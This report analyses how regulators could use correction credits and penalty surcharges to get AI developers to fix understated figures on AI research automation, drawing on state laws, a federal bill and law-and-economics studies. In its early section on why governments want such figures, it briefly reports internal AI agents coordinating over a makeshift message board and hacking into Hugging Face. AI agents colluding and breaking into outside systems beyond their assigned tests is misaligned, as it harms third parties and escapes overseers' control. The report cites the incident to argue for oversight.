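# Self-disclosure credit and correction incentives for inaccurate AI developer reports

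## What AI developers report about automated research, and how reports go wrong

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. The companies that build the most capable models now do much of their own research this way, largely out of public view. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to report to a state agency on the risks of using their models internally. Some researchers want governments to also require figures, such as the percentage of research work that AI systems do.

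A filing (a report that a developer must submit to a government body) contains an understatement when it gives a lower level of automation than the developer's own evidence supports. A developer that discovers the mistake can keep quiet or send a correction, a later submission that replaces the wrong figure and says why it was wrong. Regulators in older fields, including the US Justice Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the export-control agencies, try to encourage disclosure by waiving part of the penalty for companies that report their own violations. For a corrected filing, the waived share is a correction credit. The credit might lead developers to disclose errors sooner, but it might also make it safe for them to leave an error that benefits them in place and fix it late. A designer of such a rule has to achieve the first effect while limiting the second.

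### Why governments want the figures

The main worry about automated research is how fast it could make AI progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. If the loop runs fast enough, years of progress could fit into months, which is what they mean by an intelligence explosion. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among the paper's co-authors, so the case for reporting comes partly from people at companies that would have to report.

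Whether the loop speeds up depends heavily on the returns to research effort, written r, which compares the growth in research labour with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Progress slows over time if r is below 1, holds its pace if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Those are big assumptions, because the estimates use limited data and stylised models, and shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months could each slow progress.

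To estimate r better, outsiders would need data they do not have on how a company divides its research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research. They also cannot easily see the loop begin, because companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else gets them. A third reason for wanting figures is control, since people who do less of the research themselves may lose both the chance and the skill to notice what has gone wrong. Chan, Winter and colleagues point to an incident in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, assigned to separate cybersecurity tests, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

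An understated figure does harm in all these ways, and most of the harm comes early. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own measure, its systems completed 1% of its research work in March 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% by August. If growth like that is typical, a correction that arrives two quarters late is mostly useful as a historical record.

### What the figures would measure

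*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Five come from experiments on AI systems, such as tests of how well they replicate research papers. Two come from staff surveys. Three come from day-to-day operations, such as counts of incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the research. Four come from facts about the organisation, such as headcount and budgets. Three of the 14 illustrate what a filing might contain.

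The most direct measure of automation is how researchers spend their time. Software sorts what they do on their screens into categories: writing code, designing experiments, instructing an AI assistant, and checking its output. The company then reports the mean and median share of time in each. If people move from writing code to directing and reviewing AI systems, that is strong evidence of automation. But the software misses thinking done away from the screen, and the time shares can also shift because the company's priorities changed.

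For another metric, a developer would report how much computing power goes to training, experiments, serving customers, and "internal inference", which means running models inside the company, for instance as coding agents. A rise in internal inference relative to customer use suggests that AI is taking on more of the research. Companies track computing closely, so they have the raw numbers, but they would have to sort jobs into categories, and two companies may sort them differently.

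Capital share is cheaper to produce, since accountants already hold the inputs:

capital share = (computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

Capital share, the fraction of a company's spending that goes to research computing, should rise as AI systems take over work from staff, but it can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a hypothetical company spends $6 billion on research computing and $4 billion on staff and everything else, for a capital share of 60%. One extra $6 billion training run would raise the share to 75%, even if no AI system had taken over anyone's work. For this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues want governments to read several metrics together. They suggest confidential reporting, perhaps published only as industry-wide totals, and list capital share and the distribution of computing among the promising metrics.

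They also acknowledge that companies would collect most of these numbers themselves, that outsiders would struggle to check them, and that a company might understate its automation "for fear of government intervention". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) likewise note that admitting models work with great autonomy and little human review could attract a regulator's attention. In public, companies may instead be tempted to overstate their automation, since an impressive figure helps to sell AI agents. A regulator who finds a high number in a company's marketing and a low one in its filing has good reason to ask questions, although both may be true.

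AI developers' figures for automated research may differ widely and still all be true, because they depend heavily on the definition used. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. Its figure of 26% for August comes from a wider index of research work, described in its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and counts only the work that its model Claude "leads". Google reports that its staff use AI, to differing degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas. A reader could therefore cite a company statement for the claim that "nearly all", "four-fifths" or "a quarter" of AI research is automated.

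Even within Anthropic's index, someone had to decide what counts as one piece of work, how little human involvement makes it AI-led, and who rates it. Anthropic used its own models as raters and disclosed this. Suppose raters found that, of 100 tasks, AI led 26 and did most of the work on another 40 while a person directed each step, and people mainly did the other 34 themselves. A company could report that 26% of tasks were "led by AI" or that 66% were "mostly done by AI," and could switch between the two figures without changing how it does research.

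### What the laws require now

No law in force requires a developer to file a percentage of this kind. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that current mandatory reporting either covers internal research use inadequately or names no indicators to report. Charnock and colleagues similarly conclude that California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice touch on internal use but don't specify what a developer should disclose about it.

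The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the template for the American states. It places its fullest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The summary includes the share of research that AI carries out only if the developer's risk assessment relies on it.

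New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in late 2025 and has since overhauled it. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 in the summer of 2026, as WTTW News reported in *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonised, though only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The Illinois law also requires periodic summaries of risk assessments of internal use, much like California's, according to the bill tracker LegiScan in *IL SB0315* (2026).

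Representative Obernolte introduced a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026. Under the bill, quarterly summaries on internal use would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, targeting the California, New York and Illinois laws.

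| Law or bill | Duty on internal use | False statements and good faith | Maximum civil penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the developer's own safety framework. Exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances | $1 million per violation | California Legislature |
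| New York RAISE Act | Periodic non-public reports that cover internal use | Same core template as California and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Davis Wright Tremaine; Charnock and colleagues |
| Illinois SB 315 | Periodic summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or framework compliance, with a good-faith exception | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Davis Wright Tremaine; LegiScan |
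| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Description, in a report on each model, of how the developer has used it and expects to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models | Fines reach incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a Commission request, if intentional or negligent | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Charnock and colleagues on internal use; Article 101 of the Act on fines |
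| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule | Bans knowingly inaccurate statements in the public report on each model, with a good-faith exception | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | U.S. House of Representatives |

The California exception protects a statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. A developer that honestly believed its figure but had no sensible basis for it is still exposed. Because the exception applies to the time when the developer made the statement, its wording suggests that an honest and reasonable figure stays protected after the developer learns that it was wrong. California's law contains no express duty to correct a quarterly summary once the filer learns of an error. It provides for amending one type of report, on critical safety incidents,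 but says only that a developer "may" do so.

The federal bill has an odder gap, because its ban on false statements covers the public report that accompanies each new model but not the confidential quarterly summary on internal use. If Congress passed the bill as introduced and it displaced the state laws, that summary, the filing most likely to contain an automation figure, would lose the specific protection California now gives it. The general federal crime of knowingly making a false statement to an agency would still apply. A prosecutor could also argue that a badly wrong summary doesn't count as a summary, which would trigger the daily penalty, but that case would be harder to make than one under an express ban.

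Daily penalties do apply to false information in other filings. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must register by filing a disclosure statement with its owners, addresses and contacts, and false information in it would cost $10,000 a day. Illinois requires a similar statement. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, puts the Illinois penalty at $1,000 a day for "failure", which might cover an uncorrected falsehood or only a missing form. Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of Illinois and New York mentions no daily penalty in either state, so a New York equivalent remains unconfirmed. It is strange for the rules to be strictest about ownership forms, because an error in a company's address matters less than an error in how much of its research runs without people.

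As for credit, California's law has none for a developer that corrects itself, and neither do the reporting and penalty provisions of the FRONTIER Act. The closest the federal bill comes is a chance to "cure" before the Secretary of Commerce restricts a dangerous model, and that concerns the model's risk rather than the accuracy of a filing. The published summaries of the New York and Illinois laws list no such credit. There is some room for leniency in California, where the amount depends on "the severity of the violation" and an Attorney General or a court could treat a promptly corrected error as less severe. But a developer deciding whether to come forward cannot count on that. (Whether a fine of $1 million matters much to such a company is another question.)

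### Five kinds of error

A rule about corrections has to treat a typing mistake differently from a lie, and most of the trouble comes from errors that fall between the two. Five categories cover the range of errors reasonably well. They differ in what the filer knew when it filed and what it could have found out with ordinary effort.

The simplest kind of reporting error is clerical. The company had the right number but submitted the wrong one, for example because somebody typed 8 instead of 18 or a spreadsheet dropped a row. Records from before the filing will show the right number, so the company can usually prove quickly that the error was an honest mistake.

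When a definition changes, the old figure was correct under the old way of counting, but the new way gives a different one. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, provides an example, though not from a filing. It estimates "time horizons", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Its January 2026 table, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In March, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR published a fix to its statistical modelling that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would turn 320 minutes into 256, even though the model had not got any worse. Because METR announced the change, readers could avoid comparing new values with old ones.

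A less scrupulous company could also change its definition to hide a trend. It could adopt a narrower one in the quarter when its automation figure was about to jump, and call the change a methodological refinement. The best check is whether the company also recalculates earlier quarters under the new definition, which an honest company has every reason to do and one hiding a trend would want to avoid.

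A report can also turn out to be wrong because of facts learned later, even if the filer used a sensible method on the evidence it had. This will happen often with AI research automation, because records of who did what are poor. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that most outputs will be partly human-written and partly AI-generated, and that companies may have to build systems to track which parts are which. Until they do, the logs may credit a night's work by a team of AI agents to the researcher who started them. When the company improves its logs, last quarter's figure for work done by AI will go up.

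An error is careless when evidence that would have corrected it was available and nobody looked. For example, a company might copy out its written policy to report how much its AI systems may do without human approval. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that formal permissions may not match practice, since staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. A few conversations with engineers would have shown this. I expect lawyers to fight over the distinction between carelessness and facts learned later, which is almost exactly the distinction drawn by California's phrase "reasonable under the circumstances".

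An understatement is deliberate when somebody responsible for the filing knew that the evidence supported a higher figure and filed the lower one. Nobody has to invent a number, since an executive can pick the most flattering of three internal estimates. Employees can also understate AI's role without management knowing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that researchers may have reputational reasons to play down the part AI had in their decisions. A survey of researchers who did this would give management a low figure that it honestly believed.

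An accidental error can also become deliberate if the company repeats it after discovering it. Suppose a company discovers in May that a clerical slip made a number in an earlier filing too low, then reports the same number in July. The July filing is a deliberate understatement, even though it looks identical to the earlier one. A regulator therefore needs to know when the company discovered the mistake, as well as how it began.

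### An example developer

This report uses a fictional company, Larkfield, to make the later choices easier to compare. Larkfield is a large frontier developer in a jurisdiction that has taken the researchers' advice and added one number to the quarterly filing, the share of research work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. Each quarter, Larkfield draws a random sample of 1,000 research tasks, and an AI model rates how much of each task was done by AI. In each of the first two quarters, 80 tasks qualify and Larkfield files 8%.

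In the third quarter, a few weeks before the next filing is due, an internal team re-rates the tasks from both earlier quarters and finds that 200 of the 1,000 in each sample qualify. The better figure is therefore 20%, and both filings, which reported 8%, understated the share by 12 percentage points. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because the second team rated the same tasks, and with 1,000 tasks chance alone would normally move a figure of 8% by less than two points.

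The government sees 8% twice whatever the cause, so it cannot tell from the numbers alone which kind of error this is. A formula may have left out one team's results. The new rating guide may count work in which a person approved only the plan, while the old guide did not. The re-rating team may have had agent logs that nobody could read in the spring. Or perhaps the logs were readable all along, and a junior analyst said so, but nobody followed up. An executive may also have seen an estimate near 20% before the first filing and asked for the work to be re-rated more strictly.

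Nobody outside Larkfield has asked about the figure, and no employee has complained. Larkfield could correct both old filings, repeat the 8% and hope nobody notices, or report 20% for the third quarter and leave the earlier filings alone. The third option would mislead the government, which asked for these figures partly to spot sudden acceleration and would see a false jump from 8% to 20% in three months. That option is still tempting because every new statement would be true (assuming the share has held steady) and the company would avoid admitting anything.

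## Working out whether correcting costs less than staying silent

Larkfield knows that it told the government 8% when the better figure was 20%. Whether it comes forward depends partly on which choice it expects to cost less. Fines are the easiest cost to compare, so assume for now that Larkfield cares about nothing else, that the government would treat its two wrong filings as one violation, and that it has to decide today. (A real company could also wait, or worry about bad publicity.)

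### The basic comparison

The comparison depends on four quantities. The base penalty, F, is the penalty for the violation before any change for how the company behaved afterwards. The correction credit, c, and the surcharge for silence, a, are both measured as shares of F, so a = 1 doubles the penalty. The
chance that the government finds the error if the company stays silent is p.

A company that corrects pays (1 − c)F for certain. A company that stays silent pays (1 + a)F if the government finds the error and nothing if it doesn't, which averages p(1 + a)F. Correcting is therefore cheaper when:

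(1 − c)F < p(1 + a)F

Suppose the fine, F, is $1 million and the government has a one-in-five chance of finding the error. With a 75% credit, Larkfield would pay $250,000 to correct it. Silence would cost $200,000 on average, so Larkfield stays silent. If the government doubles the penalty for silence, that average rises to $400,000 and correcting becomes cheaper.

The fine, F, is on both sides, so it cancels out. Raising it from $1 million to $100 million would give companies more reason to avoid errors, but it would not change whether correcting an error is cheaper than staying silent once they had found one. That depends on the other three quantities. The table gives the smallest credit at which correcting costs no more than silence.

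| Chance that the government finds the error (p) | No surcharge (a = 0) | Doubled penalty (a = 1) | Quadrupled penalty (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | No credit needed |

A surcharge for silence encourages correction much more when detection is likely. At a 5% chance of detection, the government would have to waive 80% of the base penalty for developers who correct their reports, even if it quadrupled the penalty for silence. Any legal maximum also limits surcharges. Under California's $1 million limit, a regulator could double a penalty only if it was originally $500,000 or less.

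### The credit that leaves deterrence unchanged

There is a good theoretical argument for a credit as generous as 80%. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who decide whether to commit a harmful act and who gain different amounts from it. The authority examines a random share p of the population and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds has committed the act. People who care only about the average sanction, ps, will commit the act if they gain at least that much from it.

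The authority then offers a smaller sanction, r, to anyone who admits the act, and does not examine them. People who committed the act will admit it if r is no more than ps. If r equals ps, the average sanction is the same as before, so the same people commit the act. But they now report it, and the authority only has to examine people who reported nothing.

Suppose 30 of 100 companies file an understated figure, and the government examines 20% of all filings. Without self-reporting, it carries out 20 examinations and finds about six of the errors. If the penalty for self-reporting (r) equals the expected penalty for staying silent (ps), all 30 companies come forward. The government then examines 20% of the other 70 filings, so it learns of all 30 errors and carries out only 14 examinations. Companies have as much reason as before to file accurately, because the expected penalty for an understated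 figure is the same.

For a corrected filing, r is (1 − c)F and, without a surcharge, ps is pF. These are equal when c = 1 − p, so c is 80% when p is 20%. Kaplow and Shavell also find that the authority should threaten people who stay silent with the largest sanction it can, because a larger threat achieves the same deterrence with fewer examinations. In their basic model nobody pays that sanction, because everyone with something to admit comes forward.

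The "harmful act" here is filing a wrong figure. A high level of automation is not itself an offence, which makes the AI case simpler than many environmental ones. *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) models a firm that faces both a pollution limit and a requirement to report its pollution, neither of which the government can enforce perfectly. Such a firm may have to admit to the pollution as well as the false report, while Larkfield would admit only to the false report.

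If the credit is larger than 1 − p, companies have less reason to get the figure right before filing. Suppose an extra check would cut Larkfield's chance of a wrong figure from 30% to 10%. With an 80% credit, each error costs Larkfield $200,000, so the check saves $40,000 on average. With a 90% credit, a corrected error costs $100,000, so the check saves $20,000. If the check costs $30,000, Larkfield would pay for it only under the smaller credit. A larger credit can also encourage lying. An executive who thinks a falsely low figure is worth $150,000 to the company would not file it if the error will cost $200,000, but might if the company can always correct it for $100,000.

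A surcharge avoids this problem because it makes silence more expensive without making errors cheaper. In the earlier example, the 75% credit and doubled penalty led Larkfield to correct its error at a cost of $250,000, compared with an average cost of $200,000 without any credit or surcharge. The combination gets the error corrected and gives Larkfield slightly more reason to avoid making it. On this comparison alone, a designer should rely more on the surcharge than on the credit, but that changes once companies can choose whether to look for errors.

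### Fewer audits and earlier repairs

Arun Malik independently reached the same conclusion about audits in a 1993 paper on pollution. *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) explains that Malik also argued that the government would punish more violations under self-reporting but would have to uncover fewer itself. Punishing a violation the company has admitted is probably cheaper, because the government needs less evidence and the company is less likely to fight.

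For AI developers, that second saving probably matters more than the audits avoided. On the same assumptions as before, a law that covered ten developers instead of 100 would save less than one examination per round of filings. Proving that a company's figure was wrong could take far longer, since the government would have to obtain the logs, choose a definition and answer the company's experts. A company that corrects its own figure does most of that work for the government.

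In other cases, self-reporting saves no audits at all. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of police posted at a roadside to watch for bad driving. If some drivers admitted their violations in advance, the police would still need about as many officers to watch everyone else. Similarly, if the law already requires an auditor to check every developer's figure each year, corrections between audits won't reduce the number of audits.

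Processing corrections costs money too. Kaplow and Shavell calculate that self-reporting saves p times the cost of an examination but adds (1 − p) times the cost of handling a report and collecting payment, because the authority handles cases it would otherwise have missed. When p is 20%, the authority saves money only if an examination costs more than four times as much as processing a correction. An audit of research logs would probably cost well above that. Examining an undisputed typing error might not, and a regulator could reasonably accept a corrected spreadsheet without opening a penalty case.

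The strongest reason to want corrections from AI developers is the information itself. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) studies violations whose harm a firm can still repair. Firms that stay silent pay for the clean-up only if the authority catches them, while firms that report can start sooner. This earlier clean-up is a benefit of self-reporting beyond the savings on enforcement.

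Cleaning up an error in an automation figure means replacing the wrong number and letting officials reconsider what they concluded from it. If p is 20% and every company with an error stays silent, four in five of the errors stay in the government's data permanently. A government that badly needs accurate figures might accept slightly more errors in exchange for learning about nearly all of them, which could justify a credit somewhat above 1 − p. But this only applies to corrections that arrive while the figures are still useful.

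### Companies that would rather not look

So far Larkfield already knows about its error. Most companies with a wrong figure won't, and they may prefer to keep it that way.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains why a company may choose not to monitor its own staff. Monitoring lowers the company's expected fines by deterring some misconduct. But it also makes the government more likely to learn about the misconduct that still happens, for instance by demanding the company's records, and this raises expected fines. Arlen and Kraakman call the second effect the "liability enhancement effect".

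In their example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the government detects each violation with probability 1/5. If the fine for each violation is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of the monitoring. It therefore doesn't monitor. A larger fine doesn't help, because it raises the company's expected fines more with monitoring than without it.

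The same thing can happen with a correction credit. Suppose that, before Larkfield re-rated its tasks, it expected re-rating to cost $50,000 and to have a 50% chance of finding an error. If Larkfield doesn't look, it expects to pay 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million = $100,000, assuming the law penalises wrong filings even when the company didn't know about them. If it looks, it pays $50,000 for the work and, half the time, the reduced penalty for a correction.

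| Rule | Average cost of not looking | Average cost of looking and correcting any error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% credit, no surcharge | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 90% credit, no surcharge | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 75% credit, doubled penalty for errors the company knew about | $100,000 | $175,000 |
| 75% credit, doubled penalty for known errors and for failing to check | $200,000 | $175,000 |

A credit of 1 − p is no longer enough when companies have to pay to learn whether they have broken the rules. It makes a company that has found an error willing to correct it, but does not cover the cost of finding it. Murphy and Stranlund credit this result to later work by Innes. To cover that cost, the government would have to waive at least 90% of the penalty, which weakens the incentive to file accurately.

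The third row is worse. Doubling the penalty for known errors persuaded Larkfield to correct, but if the government applies this surcharge only to companies that knew, a company that hasn't looked for errors can avoid it by not looking. The fourth row fixes this by applying the surcharge to companies that failed to carry out a required check.

This is close to what Arlen and Kraakman recommend. They call a rule "duty-based" if a company's liability depends on whether it did what the law required, such as monitoring or reporting, and they show that such a rule removes the company's reason to avoid looking for violations. They prefer to combine it with a penalty even for companies that met these duties, so that companies still have a reason to prevent violations. Under this approach, an AI developer that checks and corrects its reports should pay less but usually still pay something.

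A duty to check only works if companies and courts can tell what it requires. Arlen and Kraakman warn that an uncertain standard can lead companies to check too much or too little, even if courts get it right on average. They also warn that courts find human effort harder to assess than equipment. "Take reasonable care to measure automation" would be a poor standard because companies have barely started to measure automation. A requirement to have a second team re-rate 200 randomly chosen tasks every six months would be much easier to enforce, although it might miss errors that a better check would catch.

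A required check also helps a company manage its own staff. Suppose Larkfield surveys researchers about how much they rely on AI and announces that it will compare their answers with software logs. If the researchers believe this, they will answer more carefully, and Larkfield can save money by never making the comparison. The researchers may realize this and ignore the threat. Arlen and Kraakman call this a credibility problem. A penalty for skipping the comparison solves the problem because it gives Larkfield a reason to make the comparison whatever the researchers believe.

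Another possible fix is to stop the government from using a company's own audit findings against it. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe how several states did this in environmental law. Firms, including Coors in Colorado, had faced significant fines for problems that their own audits had uncovered and that regulators might never have detected. The states then made documents from regular self-audits confidential and inadmissible in court.

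Arlen and Kraakman dislike such privileges, partly because they keep evidence about guilty employees from the authorities. They also doubt that companies would report violations on a promise that officials will ignore what they learn. A simpler objection for automation figures is that the government wants the information. A privilege that let Larkfield keep its re-rating secret would encourage it to find the true figure and leave the government with the wrong one.

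Under California's good-faith exception, many wrong figures may carry no penalty, so an 80% reduction in the fine would give a company no reason to correct them. The credit would encourage correction only if the law also penalised a company for leaving a figure in place after it discovered the mistake.

### What happened in the laboratory

Murphy and Stranlund tested several of these predictions with 180 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Each student ran an imaginary business and chose its probability of an accident, from 5% to 95%. Students earned more money by accepting more risk. In the baseline condition, the experimenters audited each student with a 60% probability and charged a $2.50 fine if the audit revealed an accident, so an accident cost $1.50 on average.

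Six other conditions let students disclose accidents for a smaller, certain fine. In three of them, students learned for free whether an accident had happened. In the other three, they had to pay 20 cents to find out, and could disclose only if they paid. Every student went through all seven conditions, playing three practice rounds and then one round for real money in each. They earned about $15 on average, on top of a $5 show-up fee.

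| Condition | Fine for a disclosed accident | Students who chose to disclose | Expected accidents | Expected audits | Expected fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure option | n/a | n/a | 91.7 | 108.0 | 55.0 |
| Free to find out | $2.35 | 38 | 82.9 | 95.8 | 58.0 |
| Free to find out | $1.50 | 79 | 91.2 | 82.1 | 72.1 |
| Free to find out | $0.97 | 117 | 111.6 | 61.3 | 98.2 |
| 20 cents to find out | $1.50 | 66 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 66.7 |
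| 20 cents to find out | $0.97 | 94 | 98.5 | 72.5 | 82.8 |
| 20 cents to find out | $0.60 | 134 | 118.7 | 51.0 | 109.3 |

Murphy and Stranlund used statistical models to calculate the last three columns from the students' choices, so the numbers are expected averages, not observed counts.

The $1.50 fine with free information directly tests Kaplow and Shavell's result because it is a 40% credit, which equals 1 − p when p is 60%. As the theory predicts, the number of accidents barely changed, from 91.7 to 91.2, while audits fell by about a quarter. Malik's prediction also held. Total fines rose from 55 to 72, but only 29 of those came from accidents that an audit uncovered.

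When students had to pay to find out, the experimenters lowered the fine to $0.97, the level at which a student who cared only about average earnings would be indifferent. Accidents then rose to 98.5, a barely statistically significant difference from the baseline. The cost of finding out also discouraged disclosure. With the same $0.97 fine, 117 students disclosed when the information was free, but only 94 did when it cost 20 cents.

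Larger discounts led to more disclosures but less care. With free information and a $0.97 fine, accidents were 22% above the baseline. Students who chose to disclose accepted an accident risk of about 69%, compared with 50% for those who didn't. With a $0.60 fine and a charge for information, accidents were 30% above the baseline, even though audits had fallen by more than half.

The students also didn't all switch at the point where disclosure became cheaper than silence. About a fifth chose to disclose for $2.35, even though silence cost $1.50 on average, and about a third stayed silent when they could have disclosed for $0.97 with free information. Differences in risk tolerance may explain this, although Murphy and Stranlund did not measure them. A credit slightly above the calculated threshold is therefore likely to persuade some companies and leave others silent.

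The experiment supports the theory on the direction of the incentives, but it provides little evidence about how large a credit AI developers would need. The students knew the exact chance of an audit, and an audit always revealed an accident. They also had to commit to disclosing before they knew whether they had anything to disclose, which may be easier than admitting to an error that has already happened. The detection probability in every condition was far higher than a regulator might face with automation figures.

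### When nobody knows the chance of detection

A regulator has to know p to set a credit of 1 − p, but there is no enforcement record for automation figures from which to estimate it.

The probability of detection, p, is the chance that the government examines a filing multiplied by the chance that the examination reveals the error. Suppose the government examines half of all filings but recognises only 40% of the understatements it examines, because the logs are incomplete or the company has a plausible defence of its method. Then p is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, even though the government audits heavily. Kaplow and Shavell allow for missed violations in the same way, and their result still holds if the authority lowers the penalty for self-reported violations to match.

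Examiners can also find errors that aren't there. If the government wrongly condemns 10% of the accurate filings it examines, a company with an accurate figure expects to pay 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 million = $50,000. A company with an understated figure expects to pay $200,000, so reporting accurately saves a company only $150,000. If the credit were above 95%, an honest company would find it cheaper to "correct" an accurate figure than to risk an examination. A nervous company could easily find a reason to do this, because automation figures depend so much on definitions.

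A company also has its own estimate of p, usually a better one than the regulator's, because it knows how many people saw the re-rating, whether any of them are unhappy, and how good its logs are. Suppose the regulator believes p is 20% and sets an 80% credit without a surcharge. A company that puts its own chance of detection at 5% would pay $200,000 if it corrected the error, against an expected $50,000 if it stayed silent, so it stays silent. If it put the chance at 50%, the expected penalty for silence would be $500,000, and it would correct. The regulator therefore hears mostly about errors it was relatively likely to find anyway, and gives those companies a bigger discount than they needed.

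Kaplow and Shavell list similar reasons why people stay silent in practice. The discount may be too small, people may underestimate the risk or not know they have broken a rule, and some may know that they are unlikely to be caught. They also observe that authorities often offer only modest discounts even when the chance of punishment is well below 100%.

Following the formula closely would mean giving larger credits for errors that are harder to detect. A typing mistake that leaves a clear trail might merit 50%, while a carefully hidden lie might merit 95%. That could be the cheapest way to get the liar to confess, but it would also reward companies for hiding things well. Most regulators would refuse on grounds of fairness. They would also have a good practical reason to refuse, because a company that can lower p by destroying records should not earn a larger discount by doing so.

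A surcharge can work even when the regulator knows only a range for p. If p is between 5% and 30%, an 80% credit for correcting and a quadrupled penalty for silence ensure that correcting costs no more than silence anywhere in that range. With a base penalty of $1 million, every corrected error costs $200,000. Without the rule, a company with a 5% chance of detection would have expected to pay $50,000 per error, so the rule makes it more careful. A company with a 30% chance would have expected to pay $300,000, so the rule makes it less careful.

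But the quadrupled penalty is $4 million, and a legal maximum of $1 million rules it out. Under that maximum, a company that sees a 5% chance of detection expects to pay at most $50,000 for staying silent, so the government can charge no more than $50,000 for a correction without making silence less expensive. For a company with revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.01% of a year's revenue. Changing the credit doesn't raise the $50,000 limit, so to charge more, the government has to raise either the legal maximum or the chance that it finds the error.

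## Setting the size of the discount: the EPA audit policy

In theory the credit should be close to 1 − p, but a regulator that doesn't know p still has to pick a number. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set two levels of credit in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), usually called the Audit Policy, which replaced a similar policy from 1995. EPA waives 100% of one part of the penalty if a company finds, reports and fixes its own violation and meets nine conditions. It waives 75% if the company misses only the first condition, which concerns how it found the violation.

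The policy describes how EPA intends to settle cases and gives companies no legal right to the discount. EPA can depart from it and doesn't apply it once a case goes to a hearing or trial.

### The part of the penalty that EPA can still collect

An EPA penalty generally has two components. The economic benefit component takes back what the violator gained by not complying. The gravity component is the rest of the penalty, and it punishes the violator in proportion to the seriousness of the violation. The 100% and 75% waivers apply only to the gravity component. EPA can still collect the economic benefit from a company that meets all nine conditions, although it may waive that amount if it is insignificant.

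EPA gives two reasons for keeping the power to collect what a company gained by delaying compliance. A company that expects to lose that gain has a reason to comply on time, much as taxpayers who pay late expect to owe interest. Collecting the gain also protects competitors who paid to comply on time.

The split also keeps a generous credit from making lying profitable. If the regulator takes back whatever a company gained from reporting a falsely low figure, the company doesn't profit from the lie, however much of the gravity component the regulator waives. But this works only if the regulator can measure the gain.

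For pollution it often can, because compliance means buying and running equipment with a known price. EPA uses a computer model called BEN, which compares the cost of complying on time with the cost of complying late. It treats the difference as money the company had the use of, and adds a return on that money up to the date when the company pays the penalty. Leaving out tax and inflation, which the model also handles, the calculation is:

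economic benefit = K × [(1 + i)^t − 1] + running costs avoided, with interest

K is the price of the equipment, i is the yearly return the company needs on its money, and t is the delay in years.

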